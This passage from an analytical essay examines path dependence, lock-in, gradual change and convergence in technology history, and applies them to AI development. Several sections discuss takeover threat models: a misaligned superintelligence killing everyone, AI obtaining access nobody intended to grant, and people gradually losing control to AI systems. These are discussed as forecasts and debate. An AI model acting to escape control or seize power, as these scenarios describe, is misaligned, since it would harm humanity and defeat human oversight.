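Mailler also describes a second rule that makes every sequence of colours exactly as likely as the original rule does. Someone picks a number between 0 and 1 at random before the start, then adds a red ball each time with that probability, ignoring what is in the urn. So nobody can tell from the record of a single urn whether red leads because of early luck or a fixed advantage. A historian looking at one technology's success has the same problem, and cannot rerun events as Lenski did with his bacteria.

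### How a market tips

In a Pólya urn, both colours almost always keep a share, but Arthur, who imagined the island of drivers, studied markets in which one technology can drive out the other. His *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989) assumes that a technology improves as more people adopt it. An earlier working paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), describes the mechanism in detail.

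Arthur imagined two types of customer, R and S, in equal numbers. R customers naturally prefer technology A and S customers prefer B, but both types also gain from choosing a technology that many people already use. They arrive in random order. An R customer's payoffs are:

- from A: a + r × (number of earlier A adopters)
- from B: b + r × (number of earlier B adopters)

Here a is larger than b, and r is the value that each earlier adopter adds. An R customer will choose B over A once B's lead is greater than (a − b)/r. S customers will likewise switch to A if it gets far enough ahead. After either switch, everyone chooses the leader, and its advantage keeps growing.

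For example, suppose that each type of customer values its favourite technology at 10 units more than the rival, and that each earlier adopter of a technology adds 1 unit to its value. The first technology to get 11 adopters ahead then wins every later customer. Reaching that lead takes 121 choices on average. If the first customer chooses technology A, A's chance of winning rises from 50% to about 55%. Each later customer has an equally large effect until one technology is 11 ahead, after which no single customer has any.

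The best time to intervene, for someone who can do so only once, differs between the two models. In the urn, it is the start. In Arthur's market, a later intervention works just as well if it comes before the market tips, so knowing how close the tipping point is matters more than acting early. Once the market has tipped, a small subsidy for the losing technology achieves nothing. A very large one could reverse the result, but it would then drive out the former winner.

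Arthur's historical examples include the petrol car. He suggested that petrol gained its decisive edge over steam in North America between 1896 and 1898, when one or two petrol designs were temporarily better than steam cars. Larger manufacturers switched to petrol, and steam never caught up. Arthur cited engineering studies suggesting that a fully developed steam car might have been preferable, though he advised caution about such claims.

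### Where AI departs from these models

AI investment may grow so quickly that early choices matter no more than later ones. Suppose an urn holds balls of two colours, and each draw doubles the total by adding balls of the colour drawn. If the urn holds one ball of each colour, drawing red adds two red balls and raises the share of red from 1/2 to 3/4. If it holds fifty of each, drawing red adds a hundred red balls and has the same effect on the share. Similarly, when each round of investment is as large as all the previous rounds combined, a late choice can change the outcome as much as an early one did.

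Ideas also spread between competitors, because developers copy one another's methods and hire one another's staff. This weakens the effect of an early lead, much as it would if each draw added two balls of the colour drawn and one of the other. The share of red would then tend towards one half from any starting point, even a million red balls and one blue, a result Mailler finds surprising. Researchers may also invent an approach that nobody was considering, which amounts to adding a third colour.

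Arthur left ownership and strategy out of his basic model. No one in it cuts prices to win early customers or tries to predict what later customers will do, whereas AI companies do both. Including this behavior could make lock-in more or less likely. Arthur found that expectations about later choices can make lock-in worse, because people may join whichever side they expect to win. But an owner who expects a better technology to succeed can also fund it so that it isn't abandoned.

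### Doubts about lock-in

The economists Liebowitz and Margolis (1995), in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, doubt that markets often get stuck with inferior technologies. They distinguish three degrees of path dependence. First-degree path dependence means only that an early choice has lasting effects, and the result may be as good as any other. In second-degree path dependence, people later regret the choice but could not have known better at the time. In third-degree path dependence, people knew of a better, feasible alternative and failed to take it. Liebowitz and Margolis consider the first two degrees commonplace and have found no convincing case of the third.

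They object on theoretical grounds that someone can usually profit from preventing a known mistake. In one of Arthur's examples, the first adopter gets 10 from technology A and only 4 from B, although B becomes better once there are more than thirty adopters. If customers can foresee this and expect a large market, they may all choose B from the start. If they can't, B's owner could subsidise the first few adopters and recover the cost from later ones.

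They also re-examine the contest between the Betamax and VHS home video formats, which Arthur had used as an example of positive feedback. Sony launched Betamax in 1975 and had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years. VHS machines, which could record for longer, went on sale there in 1977 and were outselling Betamax within months. By 1984 every manufacturer except Sony had adopted VHS. Reviews in *Consumer Reports* rated the VHS picture better twice, the Betamax picture better once, and the two equal once. Betamax's early lead was therefore not enough to protect it when customers preferred VHS.

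This is good evidence against the idea that any small lead becomes permanent. It is weaker evidence against a series of branch points, which requires only that an early choice have lasting effects, whether or not the result is inefficient. Second-degree path dependence may be the most relevant kind for AI, since developers and governments make lasting commitments before anyone knows how the technology will turn out.

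The remedy that Liebowitz and Margolis describe also works best when the people who gain from a better technology can pay for it. Sony's rivals could charge customers for longer tapes. A company can't easily charge everyone in the world for a lower risk of catastrophe, and people not yet born can't pay at all. Even so, Liebowitz and Margolis's test is useful. Anyone who says that AI development took a wrong turn should be able to name an alternative that was feasible at the time and say who could have known it was better.

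### Whether the last step cancels the earlier ones

Someone who expects a single decisive transition could accept all of this and still argue that the last, irreversible step will outweigh everything before it. If a misaligned superintelligence kills everyone, it will no longer matter who dominated the economy or whether good forecasting tools came early.

In the urn, such a step would be like someone pouring in a million balls of one colour. If that person chooses the colour by tossing a coin, the earlier draws have almost no effect on the final share. But if they choose it by drawing a ball from the urn, the earlier draws determine the odds. After a red first draw, the chance that the million balls will be red is 2/3, the same as the expected final share of red without them. The first draw therefore matters as much as it did before, even though one later event almost entirely determines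 the final share.

The objection therefore holds only if earlier choices have little effect on the odds at the last step. That could be true if alignment is mainly a scientific problem whose difficulty doesn't depend on who is in charge. It is much less plausible if success also depends on whether developers wait for a solution. Christiano thought the lack of retries made that part of the problem far harder. Early choices could affect which companies lead, how much they trust one another and whether a government can stop them.

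A related argument is that a good last step would make the earlier ones unimportant, because an aligned superintelligence could solve every remaining problem. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this for some problems. Searching by hand for new drugs makes little sense if AI will soon do it much faster, and they see limited value in preparing for nanotechnology now. But some opportunities will disappear before a superintelligence can help. For example, the United States and China might agree in advance that whoever builds superintelligence first will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. Either might sign because it prefers a guaranteed 20% of the world's power and resources to a 20% chance of all of it, but a country that has already won no longer has that reason.

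A small group could also use weaker AI to seize a country or an AI company before superintelligence exists. MacAskill and Moorhouse think this danger would come earlier than an AI takeover, because AI systems can more easily help people who already have some power than take over by themselves. Even an aligned superintelligence built afterwards might be under that group's control, and then nobody else could use it to restore the balance of power.

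## The case for gradual change without a threshold

Some forecasters expect AI to change the world over decades, through a very large number of small decisions, so no single date explains the outcome. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think slow change gives people time to adapt. But the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, and the AI researcher Jan Kulveit and his colleagues, think people could lose control of their societies just as slowly and never get it back.

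### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor describe AI as a "normal" technology, like electricity and the internet, in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They add in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that "normal" doesn't mean mundane or predictable. They think AI may matter as much as the Industrial Revolution did, so it could well meet Karnofsky's definition of transformative AI. They object to treating AI as something like a separate species and to expecting it to transform the world within a year or two.

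Narayanan and Kapoor divide technological change into stages. Invention produces new AI models. Innovation turns the models into products, such as a code editor that lets programmers check what a model has written. Diffusion spreads the products through the economy as firms retrain staff and reorganise work, and as legislators adapt the law. Laboratories can speed up invention, but diffusion depends on how fast organisations change, and for electricity, computing and the internet it took decades. *AGI is not a milestone* (2025) points out that even during the Industrial Revolution, annual growth averaged less than 3%. Growth can still transform an economy without any one year standing out. At 3% a year, an economy doubles in about 23 years and is 19 times as large after a century.

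Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with MacAskill and Moorhouse, who expect AI systems that do research to compress a century of progress into a decade. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a shortage of new findings is holding science back. They think a lead of a few months in building models would matter little in a process that takes decades.

In "AGI is not a milestone", Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan contrast AGI with the atomic bomb. Nobody could doubt that the Manhattan Project had reached its goal, and reaching it had immediate effects. They expect neither to be true of AGI. If AGI is defined by test scores, a system can qualify without being very useful, and if it is defined by its effects, whether a system qualifies depends on the world as well as the system. OpenAI's 2018 definition, for instance, is "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".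 Whether an AI system can outperform a medical researcher depends partly on whether society lets it run large experiments on people. No laboratory test could settle that, so people could recognise AGI in this sense only in retrospect.

Narayanan and Kapoor also deny that there is a level of capability beyond which people inevitably lose control. They define capability as how well a system solves the tasks it gets, and power as its ability to change its surroundings. A model that can plan a bank's investments has no power over the bank's money until somebody gives it access. Yudkowsky would reply that a sufficiently capable system could get access that nobody meant to give it. People may also have little choice about granting access if, as Carlsmith suggests, they need AI to defend against other AI systems.

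Narayanan and Kapoor answer that businesses have strong reasons to keep AI under supervision, as the makers of self-driving cars have done, and that regulators can add to those reasons. But the example of self-driving cars favours their argument, because everyone can see a crash and the company that caused it usually pays. When a firm lets AI make more and more of its decisions, any damage may be impossible to trace.

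### How the argument stood in 2026

Narayanan restated the case in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July 2026 keynote at a leading machine-learning conference. He said the framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors.

He also distinguished four developments that people often expect to arrive together: recursive self-improvement, humanlike AI, AI that transforms the economy, and superintelligence. He argued that none implies any of the others. A laboratory might achieve self-improvement without putting anyone out of work at first. Today's models could already transform the economy, but this would take a couple of decades as people remove the obstacles to using them. Self-improvement would not automatically produce a superintelligence that cures cancer, because new treatments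 often need clinical trials that take 10 to 15 years.

Arvind Narayanan draws part of his evidence from software engineering, where AI has spread fastest. In an interview with the political scientist Yascha Mounk, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary* (2026), he divided an engineer's work into rough thirds: deciding what to build, writing the code, and delivering it, which includes testing, maintaining and taking responsibility for it. AI mostly speeds up the coding. If it makes that third ten times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole job takes 70% as long, and an engineer gets about 1.4 times as much done. Even instant coding would raise this only to 1.5 times. Narayanan said that AI already writes most code and that the number of employed software engineers is still growing, though perhaps a little more slowly.

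Reliability is another obstacle. Narayanan's team tested models that three leading companies had released over about two years. Accuracy rose sharply, but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. An agent with 70% accuracy might always succeed at the same 70% of tasks, and a firm could then use it for those. Or it might fail unpredictably three times in ten at any task, in which case a job with ten such steps would go right only about 3% of the time.

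Mounk wondered whether this described only the current stage of the technology. Chatbots had been in wide use for about three and a half years, and companies built around AI from the start might need far fewer people to make decisions and take responsibility for them. If AI made all three parts of an engineer's job ten times faster, the limit of 1.5 would disappear. Employment figures from 2026 cannot show whether future models will do that.

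*AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by Kokotajlo's team at the AI Futures Project, the organisation behind *AI 2027*, predicts that AI will enter a loop of self-improvement within two to ten years, and that the resulting models will make calculations of AI's limits irrelevant. Narayanan and Kapoor's *AGI is not a milestone* had already conceded that self-improvement might cause some sudden effects, and had called for early-warning systems.

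One possible warning came in late 2026, when METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that the AI company Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, a newsletter post by an OpenAI employee, reports two reasons for doubt: Anthropic had removed a lot of data from the public version of the study, and its spending on computing power was growing even faster than its models' capabilities. The result is also compatible with the view of Narayanan, who expects self-improvement to work best on tasks where a computer can check the answer, and to do much less for creativity. In August 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor published early evidence from two case studies that AI agents could not yet do open-ended AI research. A similar acceleration on open-ended research would count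 more heavily against their view.

Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledged another limit of their argument in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026), a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, who accepts their account of the labour market but is much more worried about cyberattacks and biological weapons. Slow diffusion makes sudden mass unemployment unlikely, but it doesn't protect against attackers, who can use a new model without first reorganising a company. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI might upset the balance between attackers and defenders again, as happened in the early years of the internet, when 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines.

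They would rather strengthen the defences of hospitals, schools and power grids than try to keep dangerous models from spreading, which they think would delay the spread by a few months at most. But their case for gradual change is much stronger for the economy than for security, where the release of a single model could begin a dangerous period.

### How people could lose control gradually

Kasirzadeh accepts that change may be gradual but thinks it could still end in catastrophe. Her *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025) contrasts "decisive" risks, such as a sudden takeover, with "accumulative" ones. As Jedlička summarises her "perfect storm" scenario, the harms include manipulation by AI assistants, attacks on digital and biological security, surveillance, economic instability and violations of rights. Society might survive any one of these, but together they wear down the institutions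 that would normally contain a crisis, until a series of shocks causes an irreversible collapse.

The collapse might be sudden, but the final shock would explain little of it. In Capoccia and Kelemen's terms, this would be a tipping point rather than a critical juncture.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Kulveit and his colleagues, describes how people could lose control without a collapse. It argues that institutions serve people partly because they depend on them. Firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Culture has also depended on people to create ideas and pass them on. As AI systems take over these roles, institutions have less reason to serve people's interests.

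When people lose influence in one area, they can lose it in others. Suppose that AI systems do most paid work. Households then have less money and bargaining power, and the government collects most of its revenue from companies that own AI systems, so it has more reason to listen to those companies. The companies can also pay for AI-generated news and entertainment that make further automation seem natural. Voters who rely on this material become less likely to demand rules that would slow automation. The government then relaxes the remaining rules, AI takes over more work, and households lose more influence. Every step can be legal and benefit somebody, and the process doesn't require anyone to intend the result or any AI system to seize power.

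It would be hard to say when such a process became irreversible. If taxes on wages supplied 80% of a government's revenue and that share fell by three percentage points a year, it would be 20% after twenty years. The government would need its citizens' work much less by then, but any year chosen as the point of no return would be arbitrary.

Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with Kulveit and his colleagues about whether people will still be able to correct mistakes several decades from now. Both views are compatible with the same forecast of how fast AI will spread. Narayanan and Kapoor rely on managers, regulators and democratic politics to correct mistakes, while Kulveit and his colleagues expect people's influence over such institutions to weaken as AI spreads.

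The two sides are closer on what to avoid. In his keynote, Narayanan called a future in which AI systems own companies and hire and fire people "already dystopian", whether or not the systems are aligned. He expects that preventing it will take hard political work, but thinks people can do it.

### Milestones other than AGI

Forecasters who give up on AGI as a threshold still need something definite to predict. In a 2026 post offering advice, Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, calls AGI a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas. A loose term was enough when AI was far from all of them. Current systems meet some people's definitions of AGI but fall well short of others'. Because their abilities are so uneven, there could be long gaps between meeting one definition and the next.

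She recommends that anyone who predicts a sudden change should name the development that would cause it and explain why. Her examples are:

- Fully automated AI research, which could lead to an intelligence explosion.
- AI as adaptable as people, which could cause massive and permanent job losses.
- AI that no longer needs people for energy, chips or anything else, and could therefore do without them.
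- AI that is conscious or otherwise deserves moral consideration, which should change how people treat it.

The forecaster Ajeya Cotra develops the third idea further in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence. Her milestone is a self-sufficient AI population, which includes the chips, factories, power stations and robots that keep the AI systems running. Such a population could go on copying itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. To do so, it would have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers and chips, repair the power grid, and invent new technology when materials ran short. In early 2026, Cotra thought one might exist within five years and was more likely than not to exist within ten.

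Cotra's definition avoids one of Narayanan and Kapoor's objections to AGI because it explicitly depends on how people deploy AI. If people still ran power stations themselves, the milestone would not have been reached, even if an AI system could do that work. But she disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about how long deployment will lag behind capability. She expects the AI industry to automate itself within a couple of years of having capable enough systems, because its companies are keen on new technology and lightly regulated.

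Even this milestone would be hard to date. Cotra predicts an ambiguous period when people still do some tasks and nobody knows whether AI could manage without them. The milestone could also come too late to serve as a warning. Cotra notes that AI systems might control the world while still depending on people for physical work. In the scenario Kulveit and his colleagues describe, governments could also stop serving their citizens well before AI became self-sufficient.

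Microsoft and OpenAI tried to use AGI as a legal threshold. Their agreement excluded AGI from Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology and left OpenAI's board to decide when the company had built it. OpenAI could therefore limit Microsoft's rights by applying a definition that experts dispute. In October 2025 the companies announced that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. In April 2026 they reportedly replaced the AGI trigger with a fixed date, which both companies can recognise when it arrives, although it doesn't measure what AI can do. They may have had other commercial reasons, so the change is only modest evidence that the definition was unworkable.

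### Conflict and resistance

Jedlička mainly objects that hardly anyone fights back in the scenarios described by Kasirzadeh and by Kulveit and his colleagues. In these scenarios, feedback between the economy, culture and the state only ever makes matters worse. Kulveit and his colleagues mention the possibility of revolution but assume that security forces equipped with AI would contain it. Jedlička finds this passivity implausible because people have often organised against disruptive technologies and the conditions that came with them.

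He describes several ways in which a smooth trend could branch or reverse. People act on what they believe about a technology, as depositors can ruin a sound bank because they think it will fail. Whom the public blames for a round of lay-offs may therefore matter more than whether AI caused it. Those who lose work or autonomy might form a movement of "anti-AI radicals", opposed by "AI-loyalists" whose livelihoods depend on the industry. Many of the workers at risk are skilled professionals, who may be better able to organise than the textile workers of the 1810s.

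Countries could also diverge because their institutions differ. The European Union may be better placed to cushion job losses, while China's government can control both the use of AI and public debate about it. Some early choices may last because later ones build on them. For example, Britain settled a dispute between incompatible railway gauges by law in 1846, and the Union's victory in the American Civil War helped the same gauge replace more than twenty others in the United States. Jedlička thinks the effects of choices about training data and alignment methods could likewise persist in later AI systems.

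Personal relationships with AI might also divide people. He cites a study in which children formed strong bonds within days with robots that could not speak. People attached to AI companions might defend them politically, while others might rebel against systems that seem to restrict their freedom.

Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for a rupture that people cause because they expect a breakthrough in AI. It would take more than protest or slow regulation. Predictions that AI will save or destroy the world make such a rupture more likely, because they give people a reason to act early. The upheaval could redirect AI development, but a failed uprising could strengthen the existing order for decades. Jedlička does not estimate which outcome is more likely, and he admits that he has not turned these mechanisms into a systematic method for building scenarios.

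Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that the criticism hardly applies to them, since they reject technological determinism, the idea that a technology develops by its own logic and dictates how society changes. In his keynote, Narayanan also warned AI researchers that if they accept losing much of their work to AI without setting clear boundaries, they will provoke an even stronger political backlash. He and Kapoor count resistance among the things that can slow diffusion.

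The criticism is more serious for Kasirzadeh and for Kulveit and his colleagues, but conflict would not necessarily prevent the outcome they fear. Riots would give a government a reason to automate its police, and fear of a foreign enemy would give it a reason to automate its army. It would then depend less on people who might refuse orders. If one country restricted AI, companies could move some of the work to another. People might resist fiercely and still end up without power. Jedlička himself accepts that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest broke out.

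When people resist may matter more than how strongly. One of Jedlička's examples is the 2023 Hollywood writers' strike, in which writers demanded protection from AI. They could put pressure on the studios because the studios still needed their scripts. Workers lose this kind of leverage once employers can manage without them, and citizens lose it once their government no longer needs their taxes or military service. A movement that forms after decades of gradual disempowerment would therefore have a much poorer chance than one that forms early. Even a process without a threshold could have a period when people can still change its course fairly easily, though they might not notice when that period ends.

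## The case that different paths converge

On the convergence view, most apparent branch points affect when a technology arrives and who develops it, but have little effect on what is developed. If one company had never existed, or if protesters had delayed AI by a decade, people would still have ended up with much the same technology. The history of technology would resemble Beatty's marble in the bowl. The technology writer Kevin Kelly (2010) describes a strong version of this view, in which replaying history would produce nearly the same inventions in nearly the same order every time. Gould, by contrast, expected that replaying the history of life would produce different results each time.

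### Multiple discovery

The oldest evidence for convergence is that inventors often have the same idea at about the same time. In *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, Ogburn and Thomas (1922) listed 148 inventions and discoveries that several people had made independently, more or less at once. They concluded that an invention becomes inevitable once its preconditions are in place and doesn't depend on any single inventor. Kelly gives some of their examples in *Progression of the Inevitable*: five men had claims to the steamboat, and in 1846 two scientists independently predicted the existence of Neptune. Researchers have made simultaneous discoveries within AI too.

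The sociologist Robert K. Merton explained the pattern in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*. He thought a discovery becomes virtually inevitable when the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators are paying attention to the problem. The condition about attention weakens the claim of inevitability, because social needs help determine what scientists work on. A society with other priorities might not pursue a possible discovery for a long time.

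The inventors on such lists also had a lot in common. In *Multiple Discovery*, Ione (1999) points out that scientists work within a community and that exchange between them fosters their discoveries. A second inventor is therefore good evidence that an idea didn't depend on one person, but weaker evidence that it would have appeared in a community with different interests or funding.

### What can converge

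People who say that a technology was inevitable may mean that somebody would have invented it, that it would have arrived at about the same time, that the same person or country would have invented it first, that it would have taken the same form, or that the same institutions would have controlled it. Some of these claims can be true of a technology when others are false, as the telephone shows.

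Alexander Graham Bell filed his telephone patent on 14 February 1876, a few hours before Elisha Gray reached the patent office, as the writer Brian Potter recounts in a passage quoted by (Roughly) Daily (2025). If Bell had died as a child, people would very probably still have had telephones at about the same time. But Bell only narrowly beat Gray, and ownership of the technology was also closely contested. Western Union, the telegraph company, held the rights to Gray's invention and fought Bell's company in court until 1879, when Bell won. If Western Union had won, it would have controlled the telephone and might have set different prices or protected its telegraph business.

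Similarly, even if people are almost certain to build AI that outperforms them at research, it could matter a great deal whether one company or several build it. It could also matter whether the systems are independent agents or tools that people can check, and whether governments have already agreed on how to share the benefits. A branch point can therefore change who benefits from a capability, or whether anyone survives it, without affecting whether the capability arrives.

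### Cheaper computing

Within AI, the best-known argument for convergence is that the falling cost of computing matters more than any researcher's ideas. In *The Bitter Lesson*, the AI researcher Richard Sutton (2019) claims that over 70 years, general methods that use more computation have beaten methods built on human knowledge by a large margin. The chess program that defeated the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 relied on massive search, which dismayed researchers who had tried to program in an understanding of the game. Go followed the same pattern about twenty years later, with the help of programs that learned by playing against themselves. In a speech recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. Neural networks later did even better with less of this knowledge and more computation.

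Sutton thinks researchers keep making the same mistake because they plan as if the available computing power were fixed. Building in human knowledge helps at first, but the gains level off. Meanwhile computing gets cheaper, and a simpler method that can use the extra computing power overtakes theirs in slightly more time than a typical project takes.

If Sutton is right, removing one researcher or one clever idea would have made little difference. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who was directing frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, extended the argument to timing in a 2025 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. He said that the insights behind training neural networks came long before they had much effect, because computing was too expensive. If nobody had thought of them then, cheap computing would eventually have let any PhD student try them out. If the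 price of computing halves every two years, an experiment that costs a million dollars today will cost about $31,000 in ten years and less than $1,000 in twenty. A breakthrough can't come much before someone can afford the experiments it needs, and once nearly everyone can afford them, it is unlikely to take much longer.

An invention may still come long after it becomes possible. The scientific and technological ingredients for the maser, which amplifies microwaves and preceded the laser, were in place for decades before the physicist Charles Townes combined them. (Roughly) Daily quotes Potter's suggestion that such waits may be common. A twenty-year delay makes little difference to whether masers exist today, but in AI a delay that long could change which countries lead and how much alignment research people have done.

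Sutton's examples also leave a role for human ideas. He notes that modern vision systems still use convolution, a human design that lets a network detect the same small patterns anywhere in an image. Search and learning are also human ideas, though very general ones. The economist Brad DeLong (2025), in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, asks how far Sutton's lesson extends beyond problems that resemble search and learning. Chess, Go and speech recognition have clear measures of success. Nobody has an equally clear measure of whether an AI system has the aims people intend, so cheaper computing may improve capability faster than alignment.

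### The technological completion conjecture

In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) proposes a much more general form of convergence, which he calls the "technological completion conjecture". He suggests that unless scientific and technological work effectively stops, people will eventually gain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them. On this view, funders can change which capabilities come first, but the neglected ones will still arrive, either by an indirect route or because general progress has made the direct route so easy that it takes only a tiny effort. Bostrom also remarks that a traveller's position after one hour may be unpredictable even though she will predictably have reached her destination after five.

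He describes two ways the conjecture could be false. A technology might be physically possible but so difficult that no amount of work would produce it. Or people might never develop a technology they could have developed, even though research in general continued. The conjecture is also hard to test because it has no deadline, so a missing technology might always turn up later.

Even if the conjecture is true, it leaves open most of what people care about. Bostrom allows for points where history could have gone either way and produced quite different technological systems. If history were rerun, the Industrial Revolution might happen in another place and century, or there might be a slow trickle of inventions instead. He thinks the results of having all these capabilities may depend on the order in which people develop them, and on laws, culture, individual choices and chance. People might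 also never use a capability they have.

The conjecture assumes that research continues, so it does not imply that humanity will survive the capabilities it gains along the way. The same philosopher could therefore expect capabilities to converge and also warn that the first superintelligence might take control of the world.

### Competition as a selection mechanism

Bostrom's conjecture doesn't explain why people would adopt a technology that most of them dislike. Dafoe offered an explanation in 2015 and restated it in the interview. Scholars who study inventors at close range tend to see people with rival ideas making choices, as with the early bicycle, which could have developed in several directions. Those who study change over centuries see trends that nobody seems to have chosen, such as faster transport and taller buildings. Dafoe thinks both groups can be right, just as wind causes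 ripples on the sea and the moon causes tides.

He attributes the long trends to military and economic competition. A group can ignore a new technology until a rival uses it to become richer or stronger. Then the group has to adopt it too or lose resources to the rival. Eventually, most of the societies that remain use the technology, whatever their members would have preferred. Societies can adopt it without losing a war first, because governments and firms can foresee the danger, much as engineers test a wing in a wind tunnel instead of waiting for a plane to crash.

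Dafoe's main case is Japan. By his account, the Tokugawa regime gathered everyone who could make firearms, paid them to stop, and kept to this policy for roughly 200 years. In 1853 the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived with steamships and cannon to demand trade, and promised to return with more ships. After about fifteen years of upheaval, Japan set out to learn everything it could about Western industry.

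This is strong evidence that a country can't ignore a powerful rival's technology forever. But Japan did so for two centuries, and the interviewer, Rob Wiblin, suggested that the sea gave it more freedom than a country on the Asian steppe would have had. The case also concerns the adoption of existing technology. Perry's ships had already been built, so Japan's choice could affect only who used steam power and firearms, and when.

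The mechanism also works only if a rival goes ahead. If every country able to build a technology agreed not to, and each could check that the others complied, none would fall behind by holding back. Dafoe accepts that military competition has declined and that a more global culture can change the pressure on states, though fear of losing ground to an adversary still strongly influences national politics.

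Competition can affect institutions as well as inventions. Dafoe cites the historian Thomas Hughes on British electricity. Local power systems suited the country's idea of democracy but became too expensive, so Britain moved towards a national grid. Dafoe also doubts many claims of path dependence, including the idea that more investment would have made electric cars viable much earlier. He therefore disagrees with Arthur about how much small early events matter.

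Dafoe thinks competition largely determines which technologies spread, but that the ideas and character of a few people may greatly influence how a particular crisis ends. He gave the influence of individuals as a reason for working at DeepMind, where he could advise its leaders.

### The inventions missing from the lists

Lists of simultaneous inventions leave out anything that nobody invented. Clancy, in *How common is independent discovery?*, objects that such lists show independent discovery is possible but not how common it is, because their examples don't come from a full survey of ideas. A list of 148 simultaneous inventions could exist whether people miss very few possible inventions or a great many.

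Kelly reports that the psychologist Dean Simonton used Ogburn and Thomas's catalogue and found inventors to be almost interchangeable. In a simple model based on this idea, inventors come across possible inventions at random, and each invention gets one independent discovery per generation on average. After a generation, about 26% of the inventions will have two or more discoverers, 37% will have one, and 37% will have none. A historian could compile a long list of multiple discoveries from the 26%, even though inventors had missed more than a third of what they could have found.

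A convergence theorist can use the same model to reply that most missing inventions are only late, provided people keep searching. If they search at the same rate, the share of inventions that nobody has found falls to about 14% after two generations and to less than 1% after five. This supports Bostrom's conjecture much better than it supports any claim about when inventions will appear.

Countries sometimes abandon a technology, or never use what they have found. Scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a sheep cloned from an adult cell, in 1997, and nobody is known to have produced a cloned child since. Dafoe's mechanism again suggests a reply. A cloned child gives a country no military or commercial advantage, so other countries face no pressure to follow, whereas advanced AI promises both. The reply is plausible, but it makes convergence depend on the size of the advantage and on whether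 rivals can agree to forgo it. A few decades is also a short time to judge by, given how long Japan held out.

### Belief in inevitability

In *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), the political scientists Mark Fisher and John Severini argue that confidence in an AI transformation rests largely on views of history, which technical knowledge can't settle. Someone who expects AGI soon has to believe that non-biological intelligence is possible and recognisable, that very long historical trends are a guide to the future, and that technology will keep growing exponentially, and has to be certain of all three to call the result inevitable.

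The inventor Ray Kurzweil accepts that each technology eventually levels off in an S-curve, but thinks each gives way to a steeper one, so that overall progress stays exponential. Theodore Modis, who has spent decades fitting such curves, replies that the whole trend may be the middle of one large S-curve. Early data can hardly distinguish the two possibilities. On a standard S-curve, the percentage growth rate falls in proportion to the share of the ceiling reached, so at 1% of the ceiling it is still 99% of its original value.

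Fisher and Severini don't trust either model to cover all of history. In 2005 Modis expected internet use to level off at around 72%, but in the United States it has since reached about 92%. They also cite economists' estimate that research productivity halves roughly every 13 years. At that rate, research effort must double every 13 years to keep discoveries coming at the same pace.

Most of this criticism doesn't undermine Bostrom's conjecture, because the conjecture doesn't depend on exponential growth or a specific date. It does require the capability to be physically possible. Fisher and Severini place Bostrom among those who consider a transformation likely rather than certain, and they say they don't aim to delegitimise the wider view. Their argument is stronger against confident claims that AGI will come soon.

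Fisher and Severini also argue that believing AGI is inevitable can help make it so. In 1993 the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge predicted that people would stop at nothing to be the first to create superintelligent machines, because the winner would gain so much. Fisher and Severini conclude that if AGI does become inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors came to believe it was. More doubt about its inevitability would leave governments and companies more freedom to decide what to build.

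Dafoe has responded to a similar complaint, that treating AGI as inevitable makes citizens less able to imagine alternatives. He said that people who want to shape history need an accurate idea of what is possible, or they will waste their effort where competitive pressure cancels it out. A convergence theorist could add that if AI really gives its users an advantage, rivals will find out once somebody uses it, whatever they believed before.

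That reply works well for tools that already make money or win battles, but less well for systems that don't exist yet, because developers have to invest in those based on what they expect. Fisher and Severini don't measure how much such expectations have sped up AI, and the commercial value of today's systems might have attracted most of the investment anyway. But if two laboratories are racing mainly because each expects the other to, an agreement that both trust could remove their reason to continue.

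## Branch points in AI research, 1956 to 2012

In the late 1960s most AI researchers gave up on neural networks. In 2012 a neural network beat every rival at recognising photographs, and most of the field came back. If different paths converge, reversals like these changed only when the technology arrived. A change of direction that ended with people building a different kind of AI would be stronger evidence against convergence.

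### The perceptron controversy

The best-known early neural network was the Mark I Perceptron, which Frank Rosenblatt designed in the late 1950s with US military funding. Thomas Haigh, a historian of computing, describes it in *Between the Booms* (Communications of the ACM). Input from a 400-pixel camera passed through a layer of 512 adjustable weights to eight outputs. Training strengthened some weights and weakened others to make the answers fit the examples better. The rival approach was symbolic AI, in which programmers wrote down knowledge as symbols and gave the computer logical rules for manipulating them.

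Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, who worked on AI at MIT, analysed the perceptron's limits in their 1969 book *Perceptrons*. The simplest example is "exclusive or" (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1:

| Input A | Input B | A XOR B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

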